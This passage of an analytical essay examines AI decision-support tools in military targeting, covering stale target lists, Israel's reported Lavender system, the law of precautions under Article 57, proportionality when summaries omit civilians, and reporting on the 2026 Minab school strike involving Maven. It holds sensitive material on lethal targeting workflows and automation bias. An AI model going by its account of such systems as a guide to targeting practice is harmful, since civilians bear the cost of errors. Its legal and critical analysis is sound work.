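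Reviewing targets in advance works well while a target's file is current, but reviews go out of date. Suppose each site on a list of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance each month of changing to civilian use. After a year, the expected number of changed sites is 1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹²), or about 114, and the original review would be wrong about all of them even if it was excellent when it was done.

Keeping the list current would take less analyst time than one might expect from the wartime figures. Ten minutes a month for each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours, roughly one analyst's full-time work. Collecting new intelligence would take more resources, but the reviews depend on it, because an analyst who reopens the warehouse file and finds no images since January has nothing new to read.

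Information about a person's location goes out of date quickly. An Israeli program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked men marked as targets and alerted the army when they entered their homes. Sources told +972 Magazine that on several occasions the army bombed a house at night when the target was no longer there, because officers had not checked his location in real time. A careful review of the man's links to Hamas that morning would not have prevented such a strike.

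Earlier review also cannot cover new targets. Israel turned to the Gospel when the target bank it had built up over years ran low, so the new entries had no long history of checks.

### Whether speed erodes judgement

Witnesses raised the argument about speed at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their claim rests on the distinction between approving a target and reviewing it, though it is a warning rather than a measured finding.

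These critics argue that a fast pace does harm even when the software is good and the staff are conscientious. Time pressure encourages automation bias and gives colleagues less chance to object. Two former senior Israeli officers told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology had weakened a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could take concerns straight to top commanders. According to Altiorem's summary, a legal report on Lavender concludes that armed forces may have to make decisions more slowly to comply with the law.

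Militaries reply that processing information quickly is different from deciding quickly. A former Israeli officer said that image software cut a week's search of satellite photographs to 30 minutes. An analyst could then spend the rest of the week on doubtful cases. Faster work can also shorten the time between the last look at a target and the strike, so less can change in between. The IDF told Dwoskin that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, but there is little public evidence for this. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who supports the use of such tools, said that they had transformed the pace of the work but that he did not think they had transformed its quality.

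Both sides could be right about the same software, because its effect depends on how commanders use the time it saves. For example, ten analysts working eight hours a day have 80 hours between them. If each target takes seven hours of gathering information and one hour of judgement, they complete ten targets a day. If software then does all the gathering, they can spend all 80 hours on judgement. They would have eight hours per target if the commander still wants ten a day, but only one hour, as before, if the commander wants 80. At 1,000 targets a day, they would have less than five minutes for each.

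According to B., officers in Gaza used the time saved to process more targets. Superiors shouted for more, and on days when the list ran out, officers attacked people with lower scores. Lower scores mean weaker evidence, so these cases needed more review time than the earlier ones, but under the rule B. described, officers spent the same 20 seconds on each.

B. also made a serious argument for the machine, which was that everyone in his unit had lost someone on 7 October and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human judgement can be bad even when it is slow, and a score does not depend on the mood of the analyst reading it. But people set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, and grief or anger could affect both. One of the six officers interviewed by +972 Magazine, quoted in the Guardian, thought the policy on casualties was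 so permissive that it had an element of revenge.

The promise to spend saved time on hard cases also depends on someone recognising them. If the staff sort targets by reading summaries, a summary that omits the flour queue makes the warehouse look like an easy case. The warehouse then goes to the major, who has 20 seconds to review it, while the captain spends her hour on a file whose summary mentions a doubt.

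## What the law requires of a commander who relies on a summary

If the major approves an attack on the warehouse after reading a one-page summary for 20 seconds, he may break the law of war even if every line of the summary is true. This depends mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions attackers must take. The article uses general words such as "verify" and "feasible", and sets no minimum reading time or number of reports. Lawyers now have to apply those words to software that did not exist when the protocol was adopted in 1977.

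### The precautions in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations (official text in International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). Queguiner takes this general duty as the starting point for a list of precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack if they expect excessive harm. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.

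The duty to verify covers people who "plan" an attack as well as people who "decide" on it, so it applies to both the staff officer who builds the target file and the commander who approves it. They must check that the target is a military objective and that it is "neither civilians nor civilian objects". An analyst who asks the software only whether the warehouse is a military site has not asked about the article's second requirement.

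Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, including deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, choosing a method for recognising them, and locating the particular target. He gives the example of a staff that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective. The commander then orders the pilots to bomb from a great height for their own safety, and they hit a similar factory that is civilian. If the law required care only at the first stage, carelessness at a later stage could lawfully undo that work. The same reasoning applies to a summary. Even if staff carefully collect two hundred reports, their care does not protect the families if the summarising tool omits the one report that mentions them.

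Wolf also quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal in The Hague. In the committee's view, a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A summarising tool is part of such a system, so on this view the commander's duty begins when the headquarters decides how information will reach the person who approves attacks.

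The duty to cancel matters when new information arrives after a strike is approved. Suppose a commander approves the strike on 10 April for the morning of 14 April, and the report of the flour queue arrives on the 12th. If the software does not update the page, the queue does not become apparent to the commander. France declared when it joined the treaty that this duty requires only normal diligence, based on the information that the person deciding on the attack has. Even normal diligence would seem to include searching for new reports on a building that the staff last checked four days ago, at least when doing so takes only a minute.

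### Doubt about the target

Article 50(1) requires that persons be presumed civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) requires the same for objects normally in civilian use. Both traders and armies use warehouses, so a lawyer could dispute whether Article 52(3) covers this one.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed. Britain declared that the rule on persons applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. France made a similar point about the safety of its forces. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has the texts of these declarations in its database of laws.

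The United States took longer to accept a presumption that persons and objects are protected. From 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained one, partly because fighters might exploit it by posing as civilians. Experts called this a "clear error", Michael Meier, a US Army adviser on the law of war, recalled in a Lieber Institute commentary. The Pentagon changed the text in July 2023, and commanders must now presume protection unless the available information indicates that the persons or objects are military objectives.

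In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, writes that the Manual's new wording requires a commander to honestly believe that the target is a military objective and to exercise reasonable professional judgement. Speculation is not enough, but the Manual does not require a fixed standard of proof, and some doubt does not necessarily rule out an attack. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who contributed to the same series, agrees that forces may sometimes attack despite doubt. He and Boothby both think the test is whether the attacker is confident enough in the circumstances.

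As written, the American presumption goes further than the treaty's. Boothby cites an objection by two other lawyers, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, that it requires soldiers to treat everything around them as civilian from the start, whereas the treaty's rules apply only once doubt exists. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found that the revision created confusion about how to apply it.

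The difference between the treaty's presumptions and the American one matters less than it seems when a commander relies on a summary. The treaty's presumptions depend on doubt, and an omission can prevent doubt. A major who reads about rockets, lorries and a fence has no reason to be unsure. The American presumption does not require doubt, but information indicating a military objective displaces it, and the same summary supplies that information. Both rules protect the families only if an earlier check finds the April report or the reader notices that the latest date in the summary is in February. The families' protection therefore depends mainly on the duty to verify.

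### What "feasible" means

Attackers must do everything feasible, which is less than everything possible. Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain have declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. France's definition is nearly the same.

Wolf explains that this is unusual because a state can argue that a particular check was too great a military burden, since it would have delayed an attack, tied up staff or exposed troops to danger, although it cannot use that argument to justify deliberately bombing a civilian building. He concludes that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden, though the two need not be in the balance that the rule of proportionality demands. This test reflects what states have said they take into account, but it is not in the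 treaty, and the declarations do not explain how to compare the benefit with the burden.

The value of a check depends on how often the system is wrong. A measure that halves the errors removes 100 wrong targets from a list of 1,000 if 2 in 10 proposed targets are civilian, but only five if 1 in 100 is. The measure might be equally burdensome in both cases, so it could be legally necessary in the first and not in the second. Wolf therefore treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution. A force that has never measured how often its summaries omit signs of civilian use has no good basis for claiming that further checks would achieve too little.

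Whether checking is feasible depends heavily on the kind of check, as the invented list from earlier shows. After the software had marked 18 changed sites, 982 remained, two of them civilian. Rereading each file for an hour would take about 491 hours for each civilian site found. Searching each file for ten minutes for signs of civilian use would take about 82 hours for each site, if the search found both. A commander might plausibly call the hour-long rereading infeasible in the middle of a battle. It would be much harder to call the ten-minute search infeasible if the staff had kept the list for a year, particularly if each mistaken strike could kill dozens of people.

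Stricter standards also lead forces to miss genuine targets. In an example of Wolf's, a force attacks only people who match every feature of its profile of a fighter, and 99 per cent of those people are fighters. But only half of all fighters match every feature, so the force misses the other half. Relaxing the profile would find more of them but also expose more civilians to attack. The law allows commanders to take the missed fighters into account. Unlike tightening a profile, opening a source report can correct a mistake about one building without missing any genuine target.

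### Which information counts as available

Lawyers assess an attack from what the commander could know beforehand. Canada's declaration states that nobody can judge these decisions on information that came to light later, and Germany's excludes hindsight. This protects a commander whose careful decision turned out badly. It also means that a good outcome does not excuse carelessness. If the major never checked and the rockets were still there, he hit a lawful target but may still have failed to verify it.

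The rule excludes later information but leaves open how much earlier information counts. When the major made his decision, the April report was in his own force's files but not on his screen. States have described the relevant information in different ways, and the wording affects whether the report counts. The last column of the table is an interpretation of each phrase, not something the states declared.

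| State | Information that counts | Does it include a report in a system that the staff cannot open? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | "actually available" | Probably not |
| Germany | "all information available to him" | Probably not, unless the staff's ability to ask for it makes it available |
| Australia, Netherlands | Available, "from all sources" | Unclear |
| Britain, Canada, New Zealand | "reasonably available" | Yes, if reaching it took reasonable effort |
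| Belgium | Available and "feasible for him to obtain" | Yes, if asking for it would have worked |
| Spain | Available and "possible to obtain" | Much the same as Belgium |

Austria's wording helps the major most, because he could argue that only the page was actually available to him. But a report that opens with one click is available in any ordinary sense, just as an unopened letter on someone's desk is. The phrase "from all sources" also weakens his case. A summary draws on many sources but omits some of their information, so someone who reads only the summary has not assessed the information from all of them.

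The American Manual refers to "available" information without the word "reasonably". It also permits people to rely on information from others, which covers staff reports and presumably software. Boothby thinks this passage blurs an important distinction between considering information and relying on it. In his view, the law requires an attacker to consider all relevant information that is reasonably available and then rely on the parts that seem most trustworthy. For example, an officer may consider the drone crew's report of a queue, decide that the crew had the wrong building, and rely on other evidence, but nobody makes that decision if a summary omits the report.

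### An argument against relying on the summary alone

These rules support an argument that approving the attack from the summary alone was unlawful:

1. A check counts as verification only if it could reveal that the target is civilian.
2. A summary may exclude the fact that would reveal this.
3. Consulting the source reports was feasible.
4. Relying on the summary alone therefore breached the duty to verify.

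The first premise follows from the meaning of "verify". Rereading a summary doesn't test it, because the text is the same whether or not families are using the building. The reported check that Lavender's targets were male had the same defect, since a civilian man would pass it. Wolf reaches a similar view about a person who asks whether a machine's proposal looks right. The reviewer needs access to at least some of the data behind the proposal to have any chance of catching a mistake.

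The law prescribes no method of verification, as defenders of current practice can reply, and this is sensible because a patrol under fire and a headquarters planning next month's strikes need different checks. But a commander may not choose a method that cannot work. The exception is when no feasible check could reveal the truth, for instance when cloud hides the site and no one has a source nearby. A commander who has done everything feasible has then met the duty to verify, even though the checks could not have exposed a mistake. The commander is still left in doubt, so the rules on doubt apply.

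The most serious objection is that the second premise is true of every summary, including those that people write. Commanders have always relied on staff work. If a possible omission made reliance unlawful, almost every planned attack in modern warfare would have been unlawful, and no one reads Article 57 that way. Israel's military likewise argues that critics should look at the whole process its analysts use to verify a target, not just the software.

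The objection succeeds against the argument as it stands, but it also points to why a commander may rely on staff. The staff officers who prepare an attack have their own duty to verify. If an analyst has read the reports with civilian use in mind, the commander can rely on that work because someone has considered the relevant facts and could have objected. When software condenses two hundred reports and nobody opens them, no one at any level has considered the April report. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that people wrongly assume such systems only assist human decisions, and that using them for core targeting work can restrict or exclude meaningful human involvement.

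Human staffs also leave reports unread, so this reply cannot require a person to open every item. A more defensible version of the premise is that a commander needs some reason to believe the process would have revealed a sign of civilian use. Years of experience with a particular team can provide that reason. A test in which the software found facts planted in realistic files could too, but a vendor's assurance that the product's sentences are accurate would not.

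Another reply is that software may find more of the relevant reports than people do. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for AI to mark more civilians as targets than a human analyst would. If the software finds 90 per cent of the relevant reports and a hurried staff finds 70 per cent, then on the list with 20 changed sites the software would miss two and the staff working alone would miss six. Banning the software would then put more civilians in danger.

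This is a good reason to use the software, but not to rely on it alone. The treaty requires commanders to do everything feasible, so a commander who has adopted the better method must still ask whether a second check would add enough to justify the time and effort. If the staff ran its own search after the software, and the two missed reports independently, both would miss only 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent, and the expected number of missed sites would fall from 2 to 0.6. The gain would be smaller if both used the same search index, since their misses would no longer be independent.

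The third premise depends on the facts of each attack. If a crew is about to fire a rocket at a town, a commander may have three minutes and no practical way to open a file. The 2023 Manual gives the example of troops in contact with the enemy, who may need to respond at once. A strike that the staff has planned for a week is rarely that urgent. Even when time is short, an officer can usually check more than the one-page summary without reading all two hundred reports. With three minutes, the officer might still open the newest report on the building or ask the software whether anything on file suggests civilian use.

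These corrections narrow the original conclusion. A commander who relies on a summary alone breaches the duty to verify if there was no good reason to trust it to show signs of civilian use, a further feasible check had a real prospect of revealing them, and nobody made that check. This can be a breach even if the warehouse turns out to be full of rockets. If the strike kills the families, the decision may still have been lawful if the process was sound and the checks failed by bad luck.

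Boothby's commentary supports this reading in one respect. The Manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training or a team that argues against the proposed target, as good practice that the law does not require. Boothby thinks instead that if a force knows that a bias leads it to misidentify targets and that certain measures reduce the bias, the duty to take feasible precautions surely includes those measures. The same logic would apply to a force that knew its software omitted signs of civilian use and that a standard second question would recover many of them.

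### Four ways to miss the same fact

How these tests apply depends on where the missing fact was. In each of the following cases, the commander approves an attack on the warehouse based on a summary that doesn't mention the families.

In the first case, no one has collected the fact. The families came every week, but no drone or informant reported them. The summary left out nothing that the force knew, so reading every source report would not have helped. The commander may still be at fault, because verification can require collecting new information. If the last image was from January and a drone was free that afternoon, sending it was probably feasible. It may not have been if every drone was protecting troops under fire, and the commander then has to decide whether evidence from January still justifies the attack or leaves too much doubt.

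The law is harder to apply when the report is in a system that the targeting software can't search, as reportedly happened with an analyst's remark in the Minab case. The commander may not know that the other system exists. The report would probably not count as available under Austria's wording, but it would under Belgium's if the commander could have obtained it by phoning the unit that held it. The committee on the Yugoslav bombing provides a separate ground for criticism, because a system that can't pass on a known sign of civilian use is hard to call effective. Leaders who learned of the gap and did nothing would be more open to criticism than an officer who had never heard of it.

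In the third case, the report was one click away. The fact was available on almost any reading of the declarations, and checking it would have taken seconds. The commander's best defence is that the file contained 214 reports, nothing distinguished the important one, and opening them all would have taken hours. That defence would carry weight if opening them all were the only option, but it is much weaker if the system allowed a search for recent activity or civilian use, because one query might have put the report at the top. The designers also made the mistake more likely by placing the report behind a count that did not flag it, but the commander could still have asked for the information.

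In the last case, the summary contains the line "no images since January" and nobody asks for new ones. This is probably the clearest breach of the four, although the commander has less information than in the third. The commander could see that the evidence was old and therefore cannot argue that an omission concealed the problem. If the target were a house or a school, the gap could also be enough to trigger the presumption of civilian use. If the software attached the same warning to 900 targets out of 1,000, most of the list would rest on old evidence, which is a reason to update the list or attack less of it. That reason would remain even if the commander answered that almost every file has gaps, that such a common warning reveals little about any one target, and that following up each would require 900 drone flights.

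### Whether a force can plead its own pace

An armed force could answer many of these criticisms by pointing to the number of targets it had to process. At 340 strikes a day, the rate reported for the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, even ten more minutes on each would take about 57 hours of staff time every day. A commander might say that such a check was not practicable in the circumstances, but the commander, or someone more senior, created those circumstances by deciding to carry out that many strikes.

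The argument for accepting the plea is that speed has military value. If an air force hits all the enemy's radars on the first night, fewer pilots die on the second. States insisted that military considerations count towards feasibility, and the pace of a campaign is one of them. According to the statement on the Lieber Institute's site, the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, said of the 2023 revision that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". She tied this to good-faith assessments of the information available at the time.

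But if a force could always use its own pace as an excuse for not verifying targets, it could avoid verification altogether by approving targets faster than anyone could check them. The more targets it approved, the less the law would require for each, so the duty would be weakest in the largest campaigns, where the most civilians are at risk. A treaty that aims to protect civilians cannot sensibly have that effect.

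Wolf's test takes a middle position. He counts processing fewer targets as a military disadvantage, but one that must be weighed against the benefit to civilians, so pace alone cannot decide the question. The commander has to consider what the force would lose by attacking this target later. Waiting a day to hit a radar that guards tomorrow's flight path could lead to deaths, but the same delay would probably do little harm if the target were a warehouse that has been on file since January, and the commander could send the aircraft to another target in the meantime.

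Feasibility also depends on staffing. Those 57 hours are about seven eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could fill if it had planned to. According to Wolf, precautions apply from the moment a force chooses its method, so the planners who set the rate of attack should have asked then how many people they would need to check the targets. An officer on duty that night may truthfully say that a further check was not feasible with three colleagues and 340 files, but the people who set the rate and assigned three reviewers cannot rely on that argument so easily. The argument is strong when the enemy creates the urgency, as when a launcher is about to fire. When the urgency comes from the attacker's own schedule, the argument should count only to the extent that briefly delaying the attack on that particular target would harm a military purpose the schedule serves.

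Neither the treaty nor the declarations explicitly settle whether "all circumstances ruling at the time" include a schedule that the attacker chose. The phrase could be read that way, but an unlimited reading would make "everything" in "everything feasible" nearly meaningless.

### Proportionality when the summary leaves people out

A commander who has verified that the warehouse holds rockets must also judge whether attacking it would be proportionate. In the treaty's wording, quoted in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), the commander compares the harm that "may be expected" with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are forecasts, so an omission can distort either one. The commander will overestimate the advantage if the summary leaves out that the rockets have been moved, and underestimate the harm if it leaves out people.

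The following example is invented. A commander plans to bomb a house that an armed group uses as a command post. The summary lists four civilian residents. It omits a source report that gives a 50 per cent chance that thirty displaced people are sheltering in the basement. Assume that the bomb would kill everyone inside. On the summary, the expected number of civilian deaths is 4. With the omitted report, it is:

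4 + (0.5 × 30) = 19

Leaving out one report makes the expected harm look less than a quarter of what it is. The calculation shows only how sensitive the estimate is to an omission. The law contains no such formula. "Expected" in the treaty does not mean a mathematical average, and no rule states how many deaths are excessive for a given command post.

It also shows why an average can mislead. The expected number of deaths is 19, but the attack would kill either 4 civilians or 34. A commander might reasonably think that the command post justified 4 deaths but not 34, and the sensible response to the report would then be to find out who is in the basement. Suppose a drone could watch the entrance overnight and establish with certainty whether the thirty were there, and the commander would attack only if they were not. Half the time, the commander would hit the command post and kill 4 civilians,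 and otherwise would call off the attack and kill nobody. The expected number of deaths would fall from 19 to 2 (0.5 × 4). The omitted report would therefore have given the commander a reason to check the basement, which matters more than correcting the estimate from 4 to 19.

The report could also affect the choice of weapon and timing, which Article 57 treats as a separate precaution. If the displaced people leave each morning to collect water, the commander might attack at ten instead of at night. A smaller bomb might destroy a room on the top floor without collapsing the basement. A planner who believes only four people live in the house has less reason to consider either option.

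Fixed limits make the problem worse. Some forces have used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. If the limit were 10, the summary's figure of 4 would keep the decision at the lower level, while a figure of 19 would require higher approval. The omission would therefore also prevent a second review. Dorsey warns that decision-support systems could reduce proportionality to such a computation and push aside the contextual judgement that the rule demands. Her warning applies even if the numbers are right, since a number cannot show whether the advantage is worth the harm.

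Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects the use of AI to make the law more objective. The usual standard, that of a reasonable commander, leaves officers a wide margin of judgement. Software needs definite parameters, so armed forces that use it have to convert some of those judgements into numbers. One possible advantage is that a lawyer can inspect a written threshold and argue that it is too high, which is difficult with an officer's intuition. But a precise threshold does not make the underlying information more complete. In the invented example, an experienced commander would start from a count of four residents with or without a strict formula, and could approve an attack that they would have rejected if they had seen the omitted report.

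A reasonable commander would also consider where the figure came from. "Four residents" could mean that someone counted the people in the house last night, or that a census listed four names six years ago and the summary included no later report. A count from last night would justify much more confidence than the old census. A commander who knows that thousands of displaced people have arrived in the district has reason to question the figure even without the missing report, and could ask in a few seconds when someone last counted.

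## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 100 children, and AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. American records still listed the building as part of a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, although a fence had separated it from the base for about ten years. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the people who approved the strike apparently never learned of them.

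The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. After the November elections it still called the inquiry ongoing, the Iranian agency Mehr News reported, and it had published no findings. The public evidence therefore consists of satellite images, video and the accounts of unnamed officials. The fullest account is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, summarised by The New Indian Express, that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Some of these officials may have wanted to protect their own agency or command, and several news reports may rely on the same people.

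### Ten years of visible change

*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that images from 2013 show the school building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 there was a fence between them, and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the courtyard. Just Security, an American law and policy site, adds that the school had bright new paint and playgrounds. Reuters (2026) reported that archived copies of the school's website place the school next to the Guards' compound.

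A fence alone would be weak evidence that the school was separate from the base, because the Guards might have divided their own base. The separate entrance, the playgrounds and the people in the courtyard make that much less likely. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school lay on an active missile base of the Guards, according to the Turkish agency Anadolu. The images show a base next door, but they don't support a claim that the school was still part of it in 2026.

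The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had labelled the building a military target when it belonged to the base, and the label remained afterwards. News reports differ on what officials thought the building was. One source told The Washington Post (2026) that officials thought it was an arms depot, while the Los Angeles Times reported that the United States had classified it as a naval facility.

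### The note of 2019 and the target databases

Specialised American analysts designate a building as a possible target long before any war, under layers of oversight, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. After that, the record can go unreviewed for years, until a commander considers a strike.

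The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a platform that uses AI, but the move is years behind schedule. These details come from the Los Angeles Times' investigation, as relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

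In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official target database, and neither was at least one other intelligence database. Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody updated its entry.

The wording of the analyst's note is not public. If the analyst wrote that the building was now a school, anyone who read the note would have had reason to stop the strike. If the analyst recorded only a new fence and a second entrance, the reader would still have had to work out what they meant. In March 2026, people familiar with the operation told the news site Semafor that analysts had failed to spot the changes, overlooked the school or never entered it in American databases, according to Newser's summary. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because at least one analyst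 did spot the changes, although the observation never reached the relevant database.

### The days before the attack

Bloomberg's sources said that the collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the war left less time to prepare. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, and American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Analysts could not update every record in that time, so they began with the targets that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They left fixed sites until later, according to a July 2026 CNN investigation described in IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*. When the bombing began, the information on many targets, including the base beside the school, was more than ten years old.

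Checking launchers before fixed buildings made sense for protecting troops, because a launcher can move overnight and fire in the morning. A fixed building usually poses less immediate danger and will still be there the next day. That is a reason to delay both checking it and attacking it, with the check coming first. The school was a low priority for checking, yet it was among the first day's targets.

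The system had also flagged the information as old. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated records (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). In such cases a senior officer had to approve the target before it could go on the list, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Senior commanders gave that approval, and two of the three sources said that they did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info", one source said in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

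Central Command declined to comment on this account, and a White House official said that the investigation was continuing. It is also unclear how the approvals worked. A commander might have opened the Minab entry, read the warning and decided to go ahead, or might have waived the warnings on a whole batch of targets without looking at any one of them, in which case nobody would have made a judgement about this building.

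The age of the imagery does not fully explain the error either. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. Images from about 2019 would have been taken roughly three years after the fence went up, and an analyst noticed the changes in 2019. Unless the images were unusually poor, they should have shown signs that the building was no longer part of the base. But an analyst who opens an image to confirm the position of a known military building can do so correctly without noticing a playground.

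### The strike and the number of dead

Video from a nearby construction site shows a missile hitting the base. As the camera pans right, a large plume of smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. Experts told Cohen and colleagues that the missile looked like a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. President Trump suggested that Iran might have been responsible and claimed that it also had Tomahawks, but several munitions experts said Iran has none. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a consultancy that identifies weapons, told NPR (2026) that the United States was the only country in the conflict that used Tomahawks. He thought an intelligence failure during targeting was the most likely explanation.

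Iranian officials released photographs of missile fragments, though CNN could not confirm that the fragments came from the school. AP writes that at least one American missile hit the school. According to Anadolu, Iran's Red Crescent said there were two attacks on the school, 40 minutes apart.

Early reports left open whether American forces had aimed at the base and hit the school by accident, or had aimed at the school because they thought it was military. The Washington Post's reporting supports the second explanation. One person familiar with the strike told the newspaper that there was initially "some confusion on why it was on the target list", which implies that the building was on it. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, had no inside knowledge but told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given. He thought the main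 problem was how close the school stood to a military site. If the school had its own entry on the list, however, its closeness to the site was not the immediate cause, because that entry would have directed a missile to the school wherever it stood.

No American count of the dead is public, and the figures from other sources differ. ProPublica cites a count from Iranian health officials, who also reported nearly 100 wounded. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count. Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026) quotes Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who cited the deaths when he introduced articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Hegseth.

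| Who gave the figure | Number killed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Reuters |
| Iranian health officials | More than 165, most of them under 12 | ProPublica |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers | Cohen and colleagues |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children | The Straits Times |
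| Thomas Massie | At least 156, including at least 120 children and 26 teachers | Common Dreams |

The state media figures add up to 182 and include 40 per cent more children than Amnesty's. Massie's list also includes seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. It adds up to 156, the same total as Amnesty's, so the two counts may share a source and should not be treated as independent.

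### What investigators reportedly found

Bloomberg's sources described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, too little time and heavy reliance on AI. The target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military remained high throughout.

If all five groups of reviewers relied on the entry, the later reviews added confidence without adding evidence, because a lawyer and a commander who both read "military facility" there are not checking each other. The imagery specialists were best placed to check the entry independently, but no public account explains what they looked at.

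The investigation also covered cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians. After a series of strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce such casualties. The Pentagon then set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which once had about 200 people. According to Straight Arrow News, former personnel told ProPublica that the Trump administration had eliminated around 90 per cent of the programme. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and according to Bloomberg's sources, nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that the command restored only a handful of positions during the operations in Iran.

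A former Pentagon official quoted by Hürriyet Daily News saw the strike as a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The link is plausible, but a larger team might also have missed the school in the final rush. If the staff had three eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target, and one person would have had 86 seconds. Fourteen minutes is enough to open a recent image, but not to investigate a difficult case. The team could have contributed more in the months before the war by recording schools and clinics near likely targets without a deadline.

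Bloomberg's most important finding about AI is that some military personnel expected the Maven Smart System to detect inconsistent or outdated information behind a proposed target. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Public arguments about Minab often merge three claims: that AI identified the school as a target, that it passed on an incorrect entry, and that people skipped a check because they trusted it. Any one of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

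### Whether AI identified the school as a target

The first argument for this claim is that American forces used the software on a large scale. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets for the campaign. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The school was on that day's target list, so it is natural to suspect that the software put it there.

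One possible meaning of "identified" is that software classified the site as military. The evidence is strongly against this, because the label dates from when the building belonged to the base. The building and the base were separate by 2016, a year before the Pentagon started Project Maven. People had made the classification and failed to update it.

Another possibility is that software picked this entry out of a database of possible targets and recommended it for the first day. Nothing made public rules this out. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Such a tool can still influence which old entries get attention. But a planner who wanted to attack every building on the base could have listed the school without a recommendation from software.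 The record of who or what first nominated the target would settle the question, but the Pentagon has not released it.

Cooper has said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. That would be true under either version, since a commander can approve a target that software proposed.

### Whether AI passed on a wrong entry

This claim has better support. Bloomberg's sources said the old classification entered the targeting process through Maven, which combined it with other information and helped set priorities. Former military officials similarly told Semafor in March that outdated data, maintained by people, went into the platform. The former defence official cited earlier also said that the intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven.

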